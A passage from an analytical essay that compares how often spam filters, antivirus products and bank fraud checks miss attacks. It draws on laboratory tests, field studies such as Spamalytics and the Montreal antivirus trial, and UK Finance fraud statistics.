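Take an invented filter that scores emails from 0 to 100. Genuine emails average 20 and spam averages 80. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the filter blocks everything above a threshold. The last column gives the score that Virus Bulletin's formula would award, which is the percentage of spam caught minus five times the percentage of genuine email blocked. (The full formula also counts newsletters, at a lower weight.)

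| Threshold | Spam missed per 10,000 | Genuine emails blocked per 10,000 | Virus Bulletin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 228 | 0.3 | 97.7 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 99.2 |
| 41 | 0.5 | 179 | 91.1 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 41 brings the miss rate down to the yardstick, but the filter then blocks 13 times as many genuine emails. It would also lose its Virus Bulletin certificate, which requires a score of at least 98. That requirement is reasonable for ordinary email, where losing a customer's order can do more harm than receiving another advertisement. A defender who feared that a single message could cause a catastrophe would choose 41 or lower and pay people to check what the filter blocked.

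AV-Comparatives penalises false alarms too. F-Secure and TotalAV missed the fewest malicious files but got only its second-highest award, because they also flagged 19 harmless programs. In the business tests, vendors chose their own settings. Elastic set its malware threshold to "aggressive" and had perfect scores against web threats and 1,000 malicious files, but raised between 31 and 65 false alarms on non-business software.

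A better product can reduce both kinds of error at once. In the example, this would mean moving the two averages further apart. In the test with 10,000 files, Kaspersky had three misses and two false alarms, whereas Panda had 83 misses and 54 false alarms. Different thresholds alone could not explain that difference.

### Why the scores run high

The laboratories mostly test against attacks that are already widespread. AV-Comparatives warns in its *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026) that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked all the widespread samples in the test. For the test with 10,000 files, it stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and began testing in early March, so vendors had about a month to learn to recognise even the newest ones. Most of Virus Bulletin's spam came from Project Honey Pot, which would miss a phishing email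 written for one company's accountant because it collects messages sent to trap addresses that no real person uses.

The choice of test cases also affects the scores. AV-Comparatives evaluates tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year and discards many of them, including duplicates, ambiguous "grey" files and sites that vanish during the test. Short-lived sites and ambiguous files are probably harder than average to block, so leaving them out should raise the scores. Removing duplicates has a less clear effect, because some of them are repeats of easy cases. The test machines run a fully updated copy of Windows 11, and the laboratory drops attacks that fail because the flaw they exploit has already been patched. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a product protects a computer with old software.

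Vendors also have some control over which results become public and which settings their products use in tests. Half of the filters in Virus Bulletin's test took part privately, and their results remain unpublished. CrowdStrike entered AV-Comparatives' business test with its protection set to "Extra Aggressive". Some business products have every protection switched off by default. Customers who keep the default settings may get much less protection than the scores suggest.

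Since the start of 2026, however, AV-Comparatives has started with slightly more test cases than it needs and then dropped some of the older ones that every product caught. This lowers the scores a little and makes them harder to compare with those from earlier years.

A more serious limitation is that nobody in these tests watches what a product blocks and then tries something else. The spam is live, so it does include the tricks spammers have learned so far, and Răileanu and Luca describe several that exploit the filters' trust in well-known senders. One attacker used Jira, Atlassian's service-desk program, to send a notification that the recipient's Danish web domain had been suspended. The email came through Atlassian's normal channels and carried the company's valid signature, but the link for reactivating the domain led to a phishing page.

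Another phishing email came from a real company's Microsoft 365 account, which the attacker had probably hijacked. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's filter rated it unlikely to be spam. The text just asked the recipient to process a purchase order. The malicious link was in an attached Word document, so a filter that reads only the body of the email would miss it. A third email used a notice about a salary change to deliver ValleyRAT, a remote-control program, again through a link in a Word document.

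Tricks like these can defeat many filters at once. In August 2025, most of the filters in the test missed a campaign that sent invitations through Google Classroom. The messages asked for business offers and gave a WhatsApp number, which moved the conversation to where email filters couldn't scan it. The campaign ran for about nine days.

SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that skilled attackers succeed more often. Between April and June 2026, the London laboratory tested eleven home antivirus products, each against 75 threats circulating among the public and 25 targeted attacks. In the targeted attacks, testers acted as hackers, trying to break in and then steal data or do other damage. The products missed 11 of 825 public threats (1.3%) but 26 of 275 targeted attacks (9.5%). In half of the successful targeted attacks, the product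 did not detect the initial break-in.

One product, Webroot, accounted for ten of the 26 misses, but the other ten products still missed 6.4% of attacks. Kaspersky and Malwarebytes each stopped all 25 targeted attacks, which shows only that their miss rates are below about 12%. SE Labs used free, public hacking tools and wrote no new malware, so an attacker who wrote their own would probably get through more often. Even at the overall miss rate of 9.5%, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through at least once in seven independent tries.

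## Field measurements of spam delivery and malware infection

Laboratory tests leave out much of what people do on real computers, such as ignoring warnings, putting off updates and installing things they shouldn't. Field measurements include this behaviour, but email companies and antivirus vendors know mainly about the attacks they recognised. In the most trustworthy field studies, researchers found a way to count the attacks that the defences missed.

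### Inside a spam botnet

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet that sent spam for an online pharmacy and spread itself by email, to count the attacks that defences missed. Storm's operators issued orders from a few master servers. Some of the hijacked computers, called proxies, passed the orders on, and others, called workers, sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies, and altered the orders that passed through them. They replaced the criminals' links with links to harmless copies of the same websites, and added their own test mailboxes to the lists of recipients. Some of these mailboxes had no filter, so the researchers could check that the spam was arriving.

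The researchers therefore knew how many emails had reached each filter and could count how many got through to the inbox. The table shows the share that got through in three campaigns. One advertised the pharmacy, and the other two tried to infect the recipient's computer with a fake electronic postcard.

| Filter | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda (a university department's filter) | 0.131% | Not tested | 0.008% |
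| Gmail | 0.007% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Yahoo | 0.002% | 0.0005% | None |
| Hotmail | None | None | None |

Yahoo and Hotmail met the 0.005% yardstick in all three campaigns, and Gmail met it in two. The samples were large. Yahoo's figure for the postcard campaign implies at least 185,000 test emails, because one success among fewer emails would give a higher percentage.

However, those emails came from one botnet and three campaigns, so in effect they tested each filter against three attacks, with many copies of each. Barracuda's miss rate was 16 times as high for the pharmacy emails as for the April Fool ones, even though the two campaigns overlapped. Kanich and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the filters. The department had set its Barracuda filter to be slightly more permissive than the default. The study did not measure false alarms.

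Even a miss rate below the yardstick lets many emails through when a spammer sends hundreds of millions. About 5% of the 348 million pharmacy emails went to Yahoo addresses and 3% to Gmail addresses. At the measured rates, roughly 300 would have reached Yahoo inboxes and 750 Gmail inboxes. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted only 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole botnet probably got tens of thousands of these emails past two of the best filters of the time. Many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective filter, so a spammer who wrote to everybody could reach inboxes without beating the best ones.

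### Why a tiny delivery rate still paid

The 348 million pharmacy emails led to 10,522 visits to the copied website and 28 attempted purchases, or one purchase attempt for every 12 million emails. The researchers' site returned an error when a visitor tried to pay, so they could not confirm that all 28 purchases would have gone through. If all 28 had, the sales would have come to $2,732.

Spammers can survive on so few sales because sending email costs them almost nothing. Kanich and colleagues put the price of postal advertising at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, and the going rate for spam at just under $80 per million emails. The pharmacy emails brought in too little to cover even that rate, about $8 per million, and a spammer working on commission would probably have kept only half. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, from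 computers they had already hijacked. Their main cost would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers. Scaled up to the whole botnet, revenue came to about $7,000 a day.

The postcard campaigns did better, getting 541 people to run a harmless file that the researchers had substituted for the malware. At that rate, the whole botnet would infect between 3,500 and 8,500 new computers a day, each of which could send more spam.

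Storm also shows how spammers adapted to earlier defences. Blacklists of known spam senders had pushed them to use botnets, because a hijacked home computer starts with a clean reputation. But 81% of the workers that sent delivery reports appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point, and those not already listed when they received their orders typically appeared within an hour and a half. Filters that looked for repeated text had led spammers to vary the wording, so Storm's workers generated a different message for each address. Spammers also responded to these defences by sending more spam.

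Kanich and colleagues found the thin profit margin somewhat encouraging because it suggested that a modest improvement in filtering might put such spammers out of business. A defender can defeat criminals who want money by making spam unprofitable, without stopping every email. This approach would not work against an attacker who needs only one success and doesn't care what it costs.

### What email companies report now

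Current figures on live email come mostly from companies that sell the filters. Google, in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), says that it blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. Google was denying news reports of a major Gmail security problem, so it had an interest in reassuring people. The post doesn't give the number of attempts or a method for finding attacks that Gmail failed to recognise. Taken at face value, the claim puts the miss rate below 0.1%, a ceiling 20 times the yardstick. Microsoft counted 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026). If filters missed 0.1% of those, 7.6 million would get through.

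Microsoft publishes more detail, though not a miss rate. It compares its own filter, Defender, with rival "gateways", which filter email before it reaches the customer's mail server. In organisations that used both, it counted the threats that each product missed per 1,000 protected users. For February to April 2026, Microsoft (2026) reports that Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats than the next-best gateway. Misses per user can rank products, but they can't be converted into a miss rate without the number of attacks per user. Microsoft also decided what counted as a threat, even though its own product was being compared.

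In the same results, Defender removed 96% of malicious emails after delivery, up from 45% in an earlier report. In that earlier report, Microsoft attributed the other 55% of removals to add-on products from other companies, so the percentages appear to cover only emails that some product eventually removed. Emails that nobody ever recognised would not be counted, so the 96% figure may not mean that only 4% of missed emails stayed in people's inboxes.

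The add-ons give a rough lower limit for Defender's miss rate. These products check email after Defender has filtered it, and in early 2026 they increased the amount of malicious email caught by an average of 0.13%. If the extra emails they caught were in fact malicious, Defender missed at least that share, which is 26 times the yardstick. The true rate is higher if some malicious emails got past both Defender and the add-ons.

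Defender looks much worse in Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture* (2026), which reports that 27.1% of the threats Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft. That is the median of 696 assessments at organisations trying out Proofpoint's gateway, a rival to Microsoft's filter. The sample probably favours Proofpoint, because organisations happy with Microsoft's filter are less likely to try another. So does the denominator, which includes only threats that Proofpoint caught. Some of the difference may also reflect timing, since Microsoft took a median of 42 minutes to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked. Microsoft's figures imply a miss rate of a fraction of a percent and Proofpoint's imply more than a quarter, but neither set is good evidence of the true rate.

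According to KnowBe4, an attacker sent fraudulent requests to more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in less than three hours on June 1, 2026. In some of the emails, the attacker posed as the chief executive and asked for salary payments to go to a new account. Each organisation received fewer than two emails on average, so each had little to notice.

### Phishing that reached the mailbox

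Researchers with access to customers' mailboxes can directly study the emails that filters miss. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 800,000 phishing emails that had reached employees of several thousand organisations in January 2020, October 2020 and January 2021. All the organisations used Microsoft's email service, and about 75% had an extra filter in front of it.

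The extra filters made little visible difference. In January 2020, organisations with one received 162,564 of the 218,079 phishing emails. That is also 75%, about the share one would expect if the filters had done nothing. This is weak evidence against the filters, because the organisations that bought them may have been larger or more attractive targets. The count also includes emails that Microsoft put in the spam folder, where fewer people would see them. Still, plenty of phishing got past two companies' filters. Three-quarters of the phishing emails at organisations without an extra filter came from internet addresses that also got phishing through to organisations with one.

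Roughly one delivered email in 5,000 was phishing. The data exclude everything the filters blocked, so this figure is not a miss rate, and the labels are incomplete. Four of the seven authors worked for Barracuda, which supplied the emails and labelled them with its own detectors. The detectors looked only for phishing with links, so a message without one, such as a fake chief executive's request to change a bank account, would have counted as clean. When Barracuda added a new detector based on the study, it found 3–5% more attacks than the company's existing ones. It is not known how many attacks both the old and new detectors missed.

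The study also shows how much spammers' methods had changed since Storm. Almost a third of the phishing came from networks belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power to anyone. Blacklisting those networks would have blocked a huge amount of legitimate email, because phishing made up less than 0.01% of what they sent. Other attackers kept moving between networks, and a blacklist works poorly against them too. Of the 132 networks that sent a high proportion of phishing in at least one of the three months, only nine did so in all three.

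### A clinical trial of antivirus software

*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) reports a small trial in Montreal that comes closest to a true count of the malware that antivirus misses, using a design borrowed from medicine. Between November 2011 and February 2012, 50 people used identical Windows 7 laptops as their own computers. Each laptop had the same Trend Micro antivirus product, which updated itself and ran a full scan every day. The participants bought the laptops at a discount and could earn the money back by bringing them in once a month. At these visits, the researchers searched for anything the antivirus had missed, using tools that list browser add-ons, running processes and programs that start automatically.

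The antivirus product detected 95 separate threats on 19 of the 50 laptops (38%). The researchers found another 20 threats that it had missed, on 10 laptops (20%). With only 50 participants, the 95% interval for that 20% runs from 11% to 33%.

The researchers define efficacy as the share of known threats that the product detected, which was 95 of 115, or 83%. Two laboratories that tested the same company's antivirus in the same period gave it 98% and 99%. At a miss rate of 2%, the researchers would have expected about two missed threats instead of 20.

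However, most of the 20 were not very dangerous. Twelve were unwanted programs, such as toolbars that changed the browser's home page, and seven were adware, which displays advertisements. The last was a fake antivirus program that shut down other software and demanded payment. The miss rate depends heavily on which of these count.

| What counts as a missed threat | Threats missed | Laptops affected | Miss rate |
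|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted programs, adware and fake antivirus | 20 of 115 | 10 | 17% |
| Adware and fake antivirus | 8 of 103 | 6 | 8% |
| Fake antivirus only | 1 of 96 | 1 | 1% |

The authors report the first two versions. The third is in line with the laboratory scores, so the trial doesn't firmly establish that antivirus software is worse at stopping serious malware in the field than in the laboratory. The researchers themselves changed their minds about two of the 20 files, which they had judged clean in an earlier paper, *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013).

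The study is also biased in the other direction, because the researchers could count only what their tools detected or the users noticed, and well-hidden malware is the most likely to escape both. About half of the users with missed threats had seen nothing odd. Trend Micro helped pay for the study, but that is not much of a worry because the published result was unflattering to its product.

### Scans of millions of computers

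Larger studies rely on a second scanner to find malware the first one missed. Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool runs every month on more than a billion Windows computers, looks for certain common kinds of malware, and records whether the computer has working antivirus software. *Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015) used the tool's reports from June to September 2014 to compare infection rates on about 32 million computers in 126 countries. The average infection rate was 1.3% where antivirus software had been running and up to date throughout, and 21.4% where it had not.

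Such comparisons give a rough estimate of the miss rate. If both groups of computers faced the same attacks, antivirus software that missed 6% of them would cut infections to about 6% of the unprotected level. Medical researchers estimate vaccine efficacy in much the same way. The table applies this reasoning to four sets of scans.

| Scan | Infected, with antivirus | Infected, without | Implied miss rate |
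|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2014 | 1.3% | 21.4% | 6% |
| Microsoft, undated | 0.6% | 2.4% | 25% |
| Kaspersky, published 2013 | About 5% | Nearly 15% | About a third |
| SurfRight, 2009 | 32% | 46% | 70% |

The undated Microsoft figures come second-hand from MajorGeeks' *Is your AV software running?*, and the third row comes from Kaspersky's *One in twenty is the sad truth* (2013). The Montreal researchers cite SurfRight's figures, which cover about 107,000 users of its scanner.

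All four implied miss rates are higher than those of most products in laboratory tests, but they range from 6% to 70%, so each is weak evidence on its own. SurfRight's is probably too high because people often run an extra scan when they already suspect an infection, so its protected users would include an unusual number whose antivirus had failed. The 6% from 2014 is probably too low because Microsoft's tool searches for well-known malware, which antivirus products should also find relatively easily. Malware can also switch antivirus software off, so some computers may have been counted as unprotected because they were infected. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues suspect that infections lead people to change products, which can also interrupt protection.

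A scanner can also miss the same malware as the product it is checking. Kaspersky left its own customers out of the comparison because its scanner was unlikely to find anything that its antivirus software had missed. Infection rates for the other vendors' products ranged from about 3% to 6%. *Double-Check Before you Leap*, a similar exercise by another vendor, Bitdefender, found infections on 11.6% of computers with security software.

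Microsoft's data also suggest that no antivirus product has a single miss rate in the field. Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues compared products using reports from Microsoft's removal tool and its Defender antivirus software, and found that the ranking changed with users' age, sex and socio-economic status. A laboratory score is an average over many attacks, but different people meet those attacks in very different proportions. Botacin (2020) similarly criticises the most popular tests for giving one overall score instead of separate results for each type of threat.

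### Why products do worse in the field

Users cause some of the misses themselves. In Montreal, the people whose antivirus missed adware and toolbars had all installed them without realising it. Each month, 4–16% of participants said they closed antivirus warnings unread, and another 4–11% read them but didn't follow the advice. Expert participants, who had set up a home network, built a web page and installed an operating system, had about five times the odds of encountering malware, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 30. They may have taken more risks or spent more time online.

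New malware is another problem, because it reaches its first victims before any vendor has analysed it. In the Spamalytics study, several antivirus vendors wrote signatures for the researchers' harmless file within a few days. But most people who clicked on a link in the pharmacy emails did so within 24 hours, so a vendor that takes days will often be too late. Several months after the Montreal trial, the antivirus product still didn't flag any of the 19 files that the researchers had captured, though Trend Micro may have considered some of them harmless.

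Attackers can also make an old program look new. They can buy the same antivirus products as their victims, disguise a malicious file in different ways, and test each version privately until one goes undetected. Suppose a product detects 99% of disguised versions. An attacker who tries 200 has an 87% chance of finding at least one that it misses, and can then send only that version to victims. The product will miss that file every time until the vendor adds detection for it. Nobody counts the failed versions as attempts, so an accurate detection rate of 99% can be a poor guide to how well the product stops the attacks people receive.

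Some attackers start with software that vendors have good reason to trust. Microsoft's *Our protection metrics October results* describes two common programs, one that offered to protect the user's browser and another that installed legitimate software. Both were harmless at first but later began installing malware called Sefnit. In two months, Microsoft's removal tool found more than two million Sefnit infections on computers with up-to-date antivirus software. Many antivirus products failed at the same time because they had accepted the same two programs.

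A weakness in a product does more damage where everyone uses that product. In the 2014 data, infection rates tended to be higher in countries where one antivirus vendor dominated the market. This is only a correlation, and it was weaker among computers whose protection had worked throughout.

Old software probably also makes many real computers easier to infect than the laboratories' test machines, since they lack the updates that the laboratories install. In 2014, between 11% and 12% of computers with an antivirus product had outdated signatures or were not running the product. There is little direct evidence on other software. The Montreal trial found no link between the number of outdated applications and malware attacks, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

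Finally, even a product that matched its laboratory score would face attack after attack. Suppose it stops 99.5% of threats and a user meets 50 in a year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one infection is

1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%

Fifty threats a year is a lot for one person. The Montreal participants averaged about seven known threats each per year, which would make the risk 3.4%. But threats were very unevenly spread, and one laptop had 28 detections in four months, equivalent to 84 a year.

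An employer has to consider the risk across all staff, because an attacker may need only one infected computer to get into the company's network. If ten employees each encounter 50 threats a year, the chance of at least one infection that year is 92%. To reduce that to 5%, the antivirus software would have to miss no more than about one threat in 10,000, whereas its score of 99.5% means it misses one in 200.

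## Loss records: payment card fraud and bank transfer scams

Payment fraud has much fuller records than spam or malware because customers usually notice missing money and ask their bank to return it, whereas an antivirus vendor may never hear about the malware its product missed. According to these records, card fraud is about 0.06% of spending, but that figure doesn't measure how much attempted fraud succeeds. In 2025, criminals got about 30% of the money they tried to take from British accounts without the owner's permission.

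### How a bank checks a payment

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip is much harder to copy. It uses a stored secret key to compute a new code for each payment, and the bank that issued the card checks that code. A thief who records one code can't reuse it. Asking for a PIN then checks that the person holding the card knows the owner's number, although most contactless payments skip this step.

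Online payments don't read the card's chip, so a criminal who knows the card's number, expiry date and security code can pose as its owner. *Strong customer authentication* makes this harder by requiring two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone that receives a one-time passcode) or is (a fingerprint). European Union law has required it since 2020, with exemptions.

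The bank's software also estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, using evidence such as the amount, the shop, the device and the customer's past spending. Depending on the estimate, the bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask for more proof.

Banks protect transfers in similar ways, and British banks also compare the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. Most of these checks are meant to confirm that the payer is the real account holder. They help much less against authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the real account holder into sending the money.

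### How losses enter the records

The most detailed public records come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the trade association's members, including most of Britain's big banks. UK Finance counts one case for each card or account, so fraud on two of a person's cards counts as two cases. It counts losses before any recovery. Banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised fraud (fraud without the account holder's permission), so those victims have a reason to report it. In the European Economic Area (EEA, the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the law requires payment companies to report fraud to the authorities.

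The records are less complete for scams, because some victims never report them and others take years to realise that an investment was fake. Even published counts of unauthorised fraud can change. For the first half of 2025, UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) gives 41,746 cases of remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into someone's account online or by phone. The annual report gives only 37,646 for the whole year, so UK Finance must have revised either its data or its definition.

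### Losses as a share of spending

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, the latest year with global figures, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). Nilson Report, a trade publication, surveys more than 2,000 financial institutions and payment businesses. The table compares its figure with those for three smaller areas.

| Payments covered | Period | Fraud | Share of value |
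|---|---|---|---|
| Cards worldwide | 2024 | $33.41 billion | 0.064% |
| Cards issued in Australia | Year to June 2025 | A$854 million | 0.072% |
| Cards issued in the UK | 2025 | £594.9 million | 0.057% |
| All payments in the EEA | 2024 | €4.2 billion | 0.002% |

The worldwide rate is 6.43 cents per $100, but the rate is much higher in the United States, which had 26% of card spending and 42% of the fraud. Those shares imply about 10 cents per $100 in the United States and 5 cents elsewhere. Nilson Report points out that Americans buy more online, where fraud is easier.

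*FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* (Evans and McGregor, 2026) puts Australian card fraud at 71.8 cents per $1,000. The British figure depends on the method. UK Finance put card fraud at 6.9p per £100 of purchases in the first half of 2025, compared with 5.7p per £100 of turnover in the annual report, possibly because turnover includes cash withdrawals.

The European rate, from the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025), is much lower mainly because it includes bank transfers as well as cards. Some of these transfers are very large payments between companies, which add a lot to the total value but probably little to the fraud.

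Comparing fraud rates by number of payments can give the opposite result to comparing them by value. Delesalle and Davey (2026), in *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor*, compare British payments in general with "open banking" payments, which customers start through another company's app or website. In 2025, fraud made up 0.043% of all payments by number and 0.026% by value. The open banking rate was lower by number, at 0.017%, but higher by value, at 0.035%. Delesalle and Davey, who work for the body that sets open banking's standards, suggest that customers use it more for large payments.

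The EEA's 0.002% doesn't show that its defences meet the yardstick of 0.005%, because the yardstick is a share of attempted attacks, while the EEA figure is a share of all payments, nearly all of which are honest.

### Losses as a share of attempted fraud

UK Finance also publishes the value of the unauthorised fraud that its members stopped. The last column below uses this figure to show the money lost as a share of the total lost and stopped.

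| Type of fraud | Stopped | Lost | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, 2025 | £1,333.3 million | £594.9 million | 31% |
| Remote banking, 2025 | £240.2 million | £104.4 million | 30% |
| Cheques, 2025 | £107.4 million | £4.1 million | 4% |
| All unauthorised fraud, 2025 | £1,680.9 million | £703.4 million | 30% |
| All unauthorised fraud, first half of 2026 | £810.5 million | £343.5 million | 30% |

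The figures for 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which reports UK Finance's latest data.

In 2025, 99.94% of British card spending was free of recorded fraud, and banks stopped 69% of attempted card fraud. The first figure is high mainly because few people try to commit fraud. If banks had stopped nothing and criminals had tried no harder than they did, card fraud would have come to £1.93 billion, or about 0.18% of spending, still leaving about 99.8% free of fraud.

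The diffusion argument is about what happens when somebody attacks, so it requires the second kind of figure. A miss rate of 30% is about 6,000 times the yardstick, though British banks have improved since 2016, when 39% of attempted card fraud got through.

### What banks count as prevented

The 30% figure is much less certain than the loss figures because UK Finance doesn't define "prevented". It reports the amount of money prevented but not the number of attempts, and it doesn't count an unsuccessful attempt as a case.

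Some of the money that banks say they stopped may never have been at risk. A bank might count an honest payment as prevented fraud if it blocks the payment by mistake and never finds out. If a thief tries the same stolen card five times, the bank might add every refusal to its total. If the fifth attempt succeeds, the thief gets the money even though the bank stopped 80% of the attempts.

Other prevented fraud probably doesn't appear in the total. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit passed 2.8 million compromised card numbers to the banks that issued them. A bank that cancels such a card may stop a fraud before anyone attempts a payment, leaving nothing to record.

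These errors would have to be enormous to change the comparison with the yardstick. If half of the £1.68 billion was honest payments or repeated attempts, 46% of attempted fraud got through. If banks recorded only half of what they stopped, 17% did. For losses of £703 million to be a miss rate of 0.005%, banks would have had to stop about £14 trillion of fraud, more than 13 times all the money spent on British cards that year.

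The share of money that gets through can also differ from the share of attempts that get through. The average card case in 2025 cost £158. If the average blocked attempt was twice that, because banks check large payments more closely, about 47% of attempts got through. If it was half that, 18% did. UK Finance does not publish the average size of a blocked attempt.

The ratio can be very unstable. For cheques, it fell from 31% in 2023 to 4% in 2025, the best result in the table. Losses fell only slightly over that period, while the value of attempted fraud that was stopped rose almost ninefold. Cheque fraud is now rare, with 795 successful cases in 2025, so a few very large failed attempts could have caused most of the change.

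The calculation leaves out APP fraud because UK Finance publishes no total for how much of it banks prevented. One scheme, in which branch staff call the police when a customer seems to be paying a criminal, stopped £58.8 million in 2025. Adding the £576.4 million of APP losses to the other losses, without adding anything for prevented fraud, raises the share that got through to 43%. That is probably too high, since banks also stop some of these scams online.

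### From copied cards to stolen details

British losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. They had been falling since 2008, and UK Finance credits chips for the decline. Criminals still copy magnetic stripes, but they typically use the copies in countries where machines don't yet require a chip.

Chips gave no protection to a card number typed into a website. Purchases made remotely with stolen card details, mostly online, accounted for 71% of British card fraud by value in 2025. The figures only partly support the idea that counterfeiters moved online. The remote share was already 70% in 2016, when losses from remote purchases were slightly higher than in 2025. Over those nine years, criminals lost most of their income from counterfeit cards and did not make it up through remote purchases. Any such move must have happened mainly before 2016, when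 the growth of online shopping would have increased online fraud anyway.

The number of remote purchase cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Banks had become better at limiting each theft, and criminals responded by stealing from more people.

Strong authentication pushed fraud towards places that don't require it. EBA reports that the card fraud rate was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA. This ratio exaggerates the effect of authentication if payments abroad are riskier for other reasons, such as being made online more often. Evans and McGregor make a fairer comparison by looking only at online payments. Australians lost $10.75 per $1,000 spent online with overseas merchants, and 75 cents per $1,000 with domestic ones. Overseas online purchases made up 3% of card spending but 52% of card fraud, and almost none of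 the fraudulent ones had gone through strong authentication.

The same comparison can mislead for bank transfers. Authenticated transfers sometimes have a higher fraud rate than others, but this doesn't show that authentication causes fraud. PwC Legal attributes the difference mainly to banks using authentication on riskier or larger payments.

Criminals also found ways to get past the checks. They persuade cardholders to reveal a one-time passcode, then use it to add the card to a digital wallet or approve a purchase. In another scheme, a criminal sets up a fake shop on social media, takes a customer's payment for a discounted product, and buys the product from a real retailer with somebody else's stolen card. If the product arrives, the customer has no reason to complain.

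### From breaking in to persuading the payer

Remote banking losses in Britain fell by 27% in 2025, to £104.4 million, while authorised push payment (APP) losses rose by 19%, to £576.4 million. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection software, says in a statement published by UK Finance (2026) that criminals have shifted "from hacking systems to manipulating people".

Such displacement is plausible, but the two totals are weak evidence for it. Remote banking losses fell by £39 million while APP losses rose by £92 million, so displacement could not explain even half of the rise. Both kinds of loss also peaked in 2021. UK Finance attributes part of the fall in remote banking fraud to customers using online and telephone banking less.

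There is better evidence of adaptation within APP fraud. In some scams, such as false invoices or calls from fake bank officials, the victim means to pay someone legitimate but the money goes to a criminal. In others, such as investment and romance scams, the victim means to pay the person who turns out to be a criminal.

| Year | Victim meant to pay somebody else | Victim meant to pay the criminal |
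|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220 million | £201 million |
| 2021 | £284 million | £299 million |
| 2024 | £160 million | £324 million |
| 2025 | £139 million | £437 million |

Banks have tools that work on the first group. A customer who thinks an account belongs to their solicitor may stop when the bank warns that the name doesn't match. Banks can also warn customers that no real official would ask them to move money to a "safe account". These warnings do much less for someone who trusts the payee and knows whom they are paying. The criminal can also start with small payments to avoid suspicion. Romance scams in 2025 averaged 9.7 payments each.

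UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, so the table doesn't show exactly when the scams took place. Many of the investment scams in the 2025 figures probably began earlier. According to Business Quarter, APP losses continued to rise in the first half of 2026, reaching £316 million, up 22% on the same period in 2025, while unauthorised losses fell by 2%.

Criminals may also move between banks. Delesalle and Davey describe cases in which fraud through a particular open banking company rose at one bank and then seemed to shift to another. They suggest the first bank may have tightened its checks, but they can't rule out delays in reporting.

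### Who pays for a scam

Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, and apply to domestic transfers through the Faster Payments and CHAPS systems. The usual limit is £85,000, and victims have 13 months to claim. In the first 15 months, victims got back 89% of the money that the rules covered, according to UK Finance. The share was lower for all APP losses in 2025, at 61%, because that total includes international transfers and losses by larger companies, which the rules don't cover.

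The reimbursement rules give banks a stronger reason to stop scams, because a bank that lets one through may have to pay for it. In the EEA, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, so their banks had less to gain from prevention. However, customers who expect a refund may take less care.

It is too early to say which effect is larger in Britain. APP losses rose in the first full year of the rules, but they might have risen faster without the rules. BioCatch counted 62% more attempted scams in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Reimbursement also doesn't reduce the criminal's income, because the bank repays the victim without recovering the stolen money.

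The consumer group Which? points out that APP losses in 2025 rose by 40% through international payments and by 37% through transfers between accounts at the same bank, neither of which the rules cover. Banks may have tightened their checks most where they would have to pay. But these two kinds of transfer account for only about a quarter of the £92 million rise in APP losses, and most of the rise came through Faster Payments, which the rules do cover.

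UK Finance wants technology and telecommunications companies to pay towards preventing fraud, since 66% of APP cases start online and 17% through telecommunications. The banks would gain from sharing the costs, but their argument about incentives is sound. A website that earns money from a scam advertisement and pays nothing to the victim has little financial reason to remove it. Evans and McGregor cite a Reuters report suggesting that Meta earns $7 billion a year from such advertisements.

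### The economic case for tolerating fraud

A bank gains from stricter checks only as long as the fraud they prevent would have cost more than the checks do. The costs include software, staff and the business lost when the bank turns away honest customers.

Suppose a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. Approving a fraud costs the bank v, and refusing an honest payment costs it c, in lost fees and annoyed customers. The expected cost is pv if the bank approves the payment and (1 − p)c if it refuses. Refusing is cheaper when

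p > c / (v + c)

If a fraud costs £100 and a wrongful refusal costs £5, refusing a payment saves money on average only if its chance of being fraudulent is above 4.8%. The bank should therefore approve a payment that it knows has a 4% chance of being fraudulent.

The table applies this to an invented bank whose software sorts suspicious payments into four groups, with 500 frauds in each.

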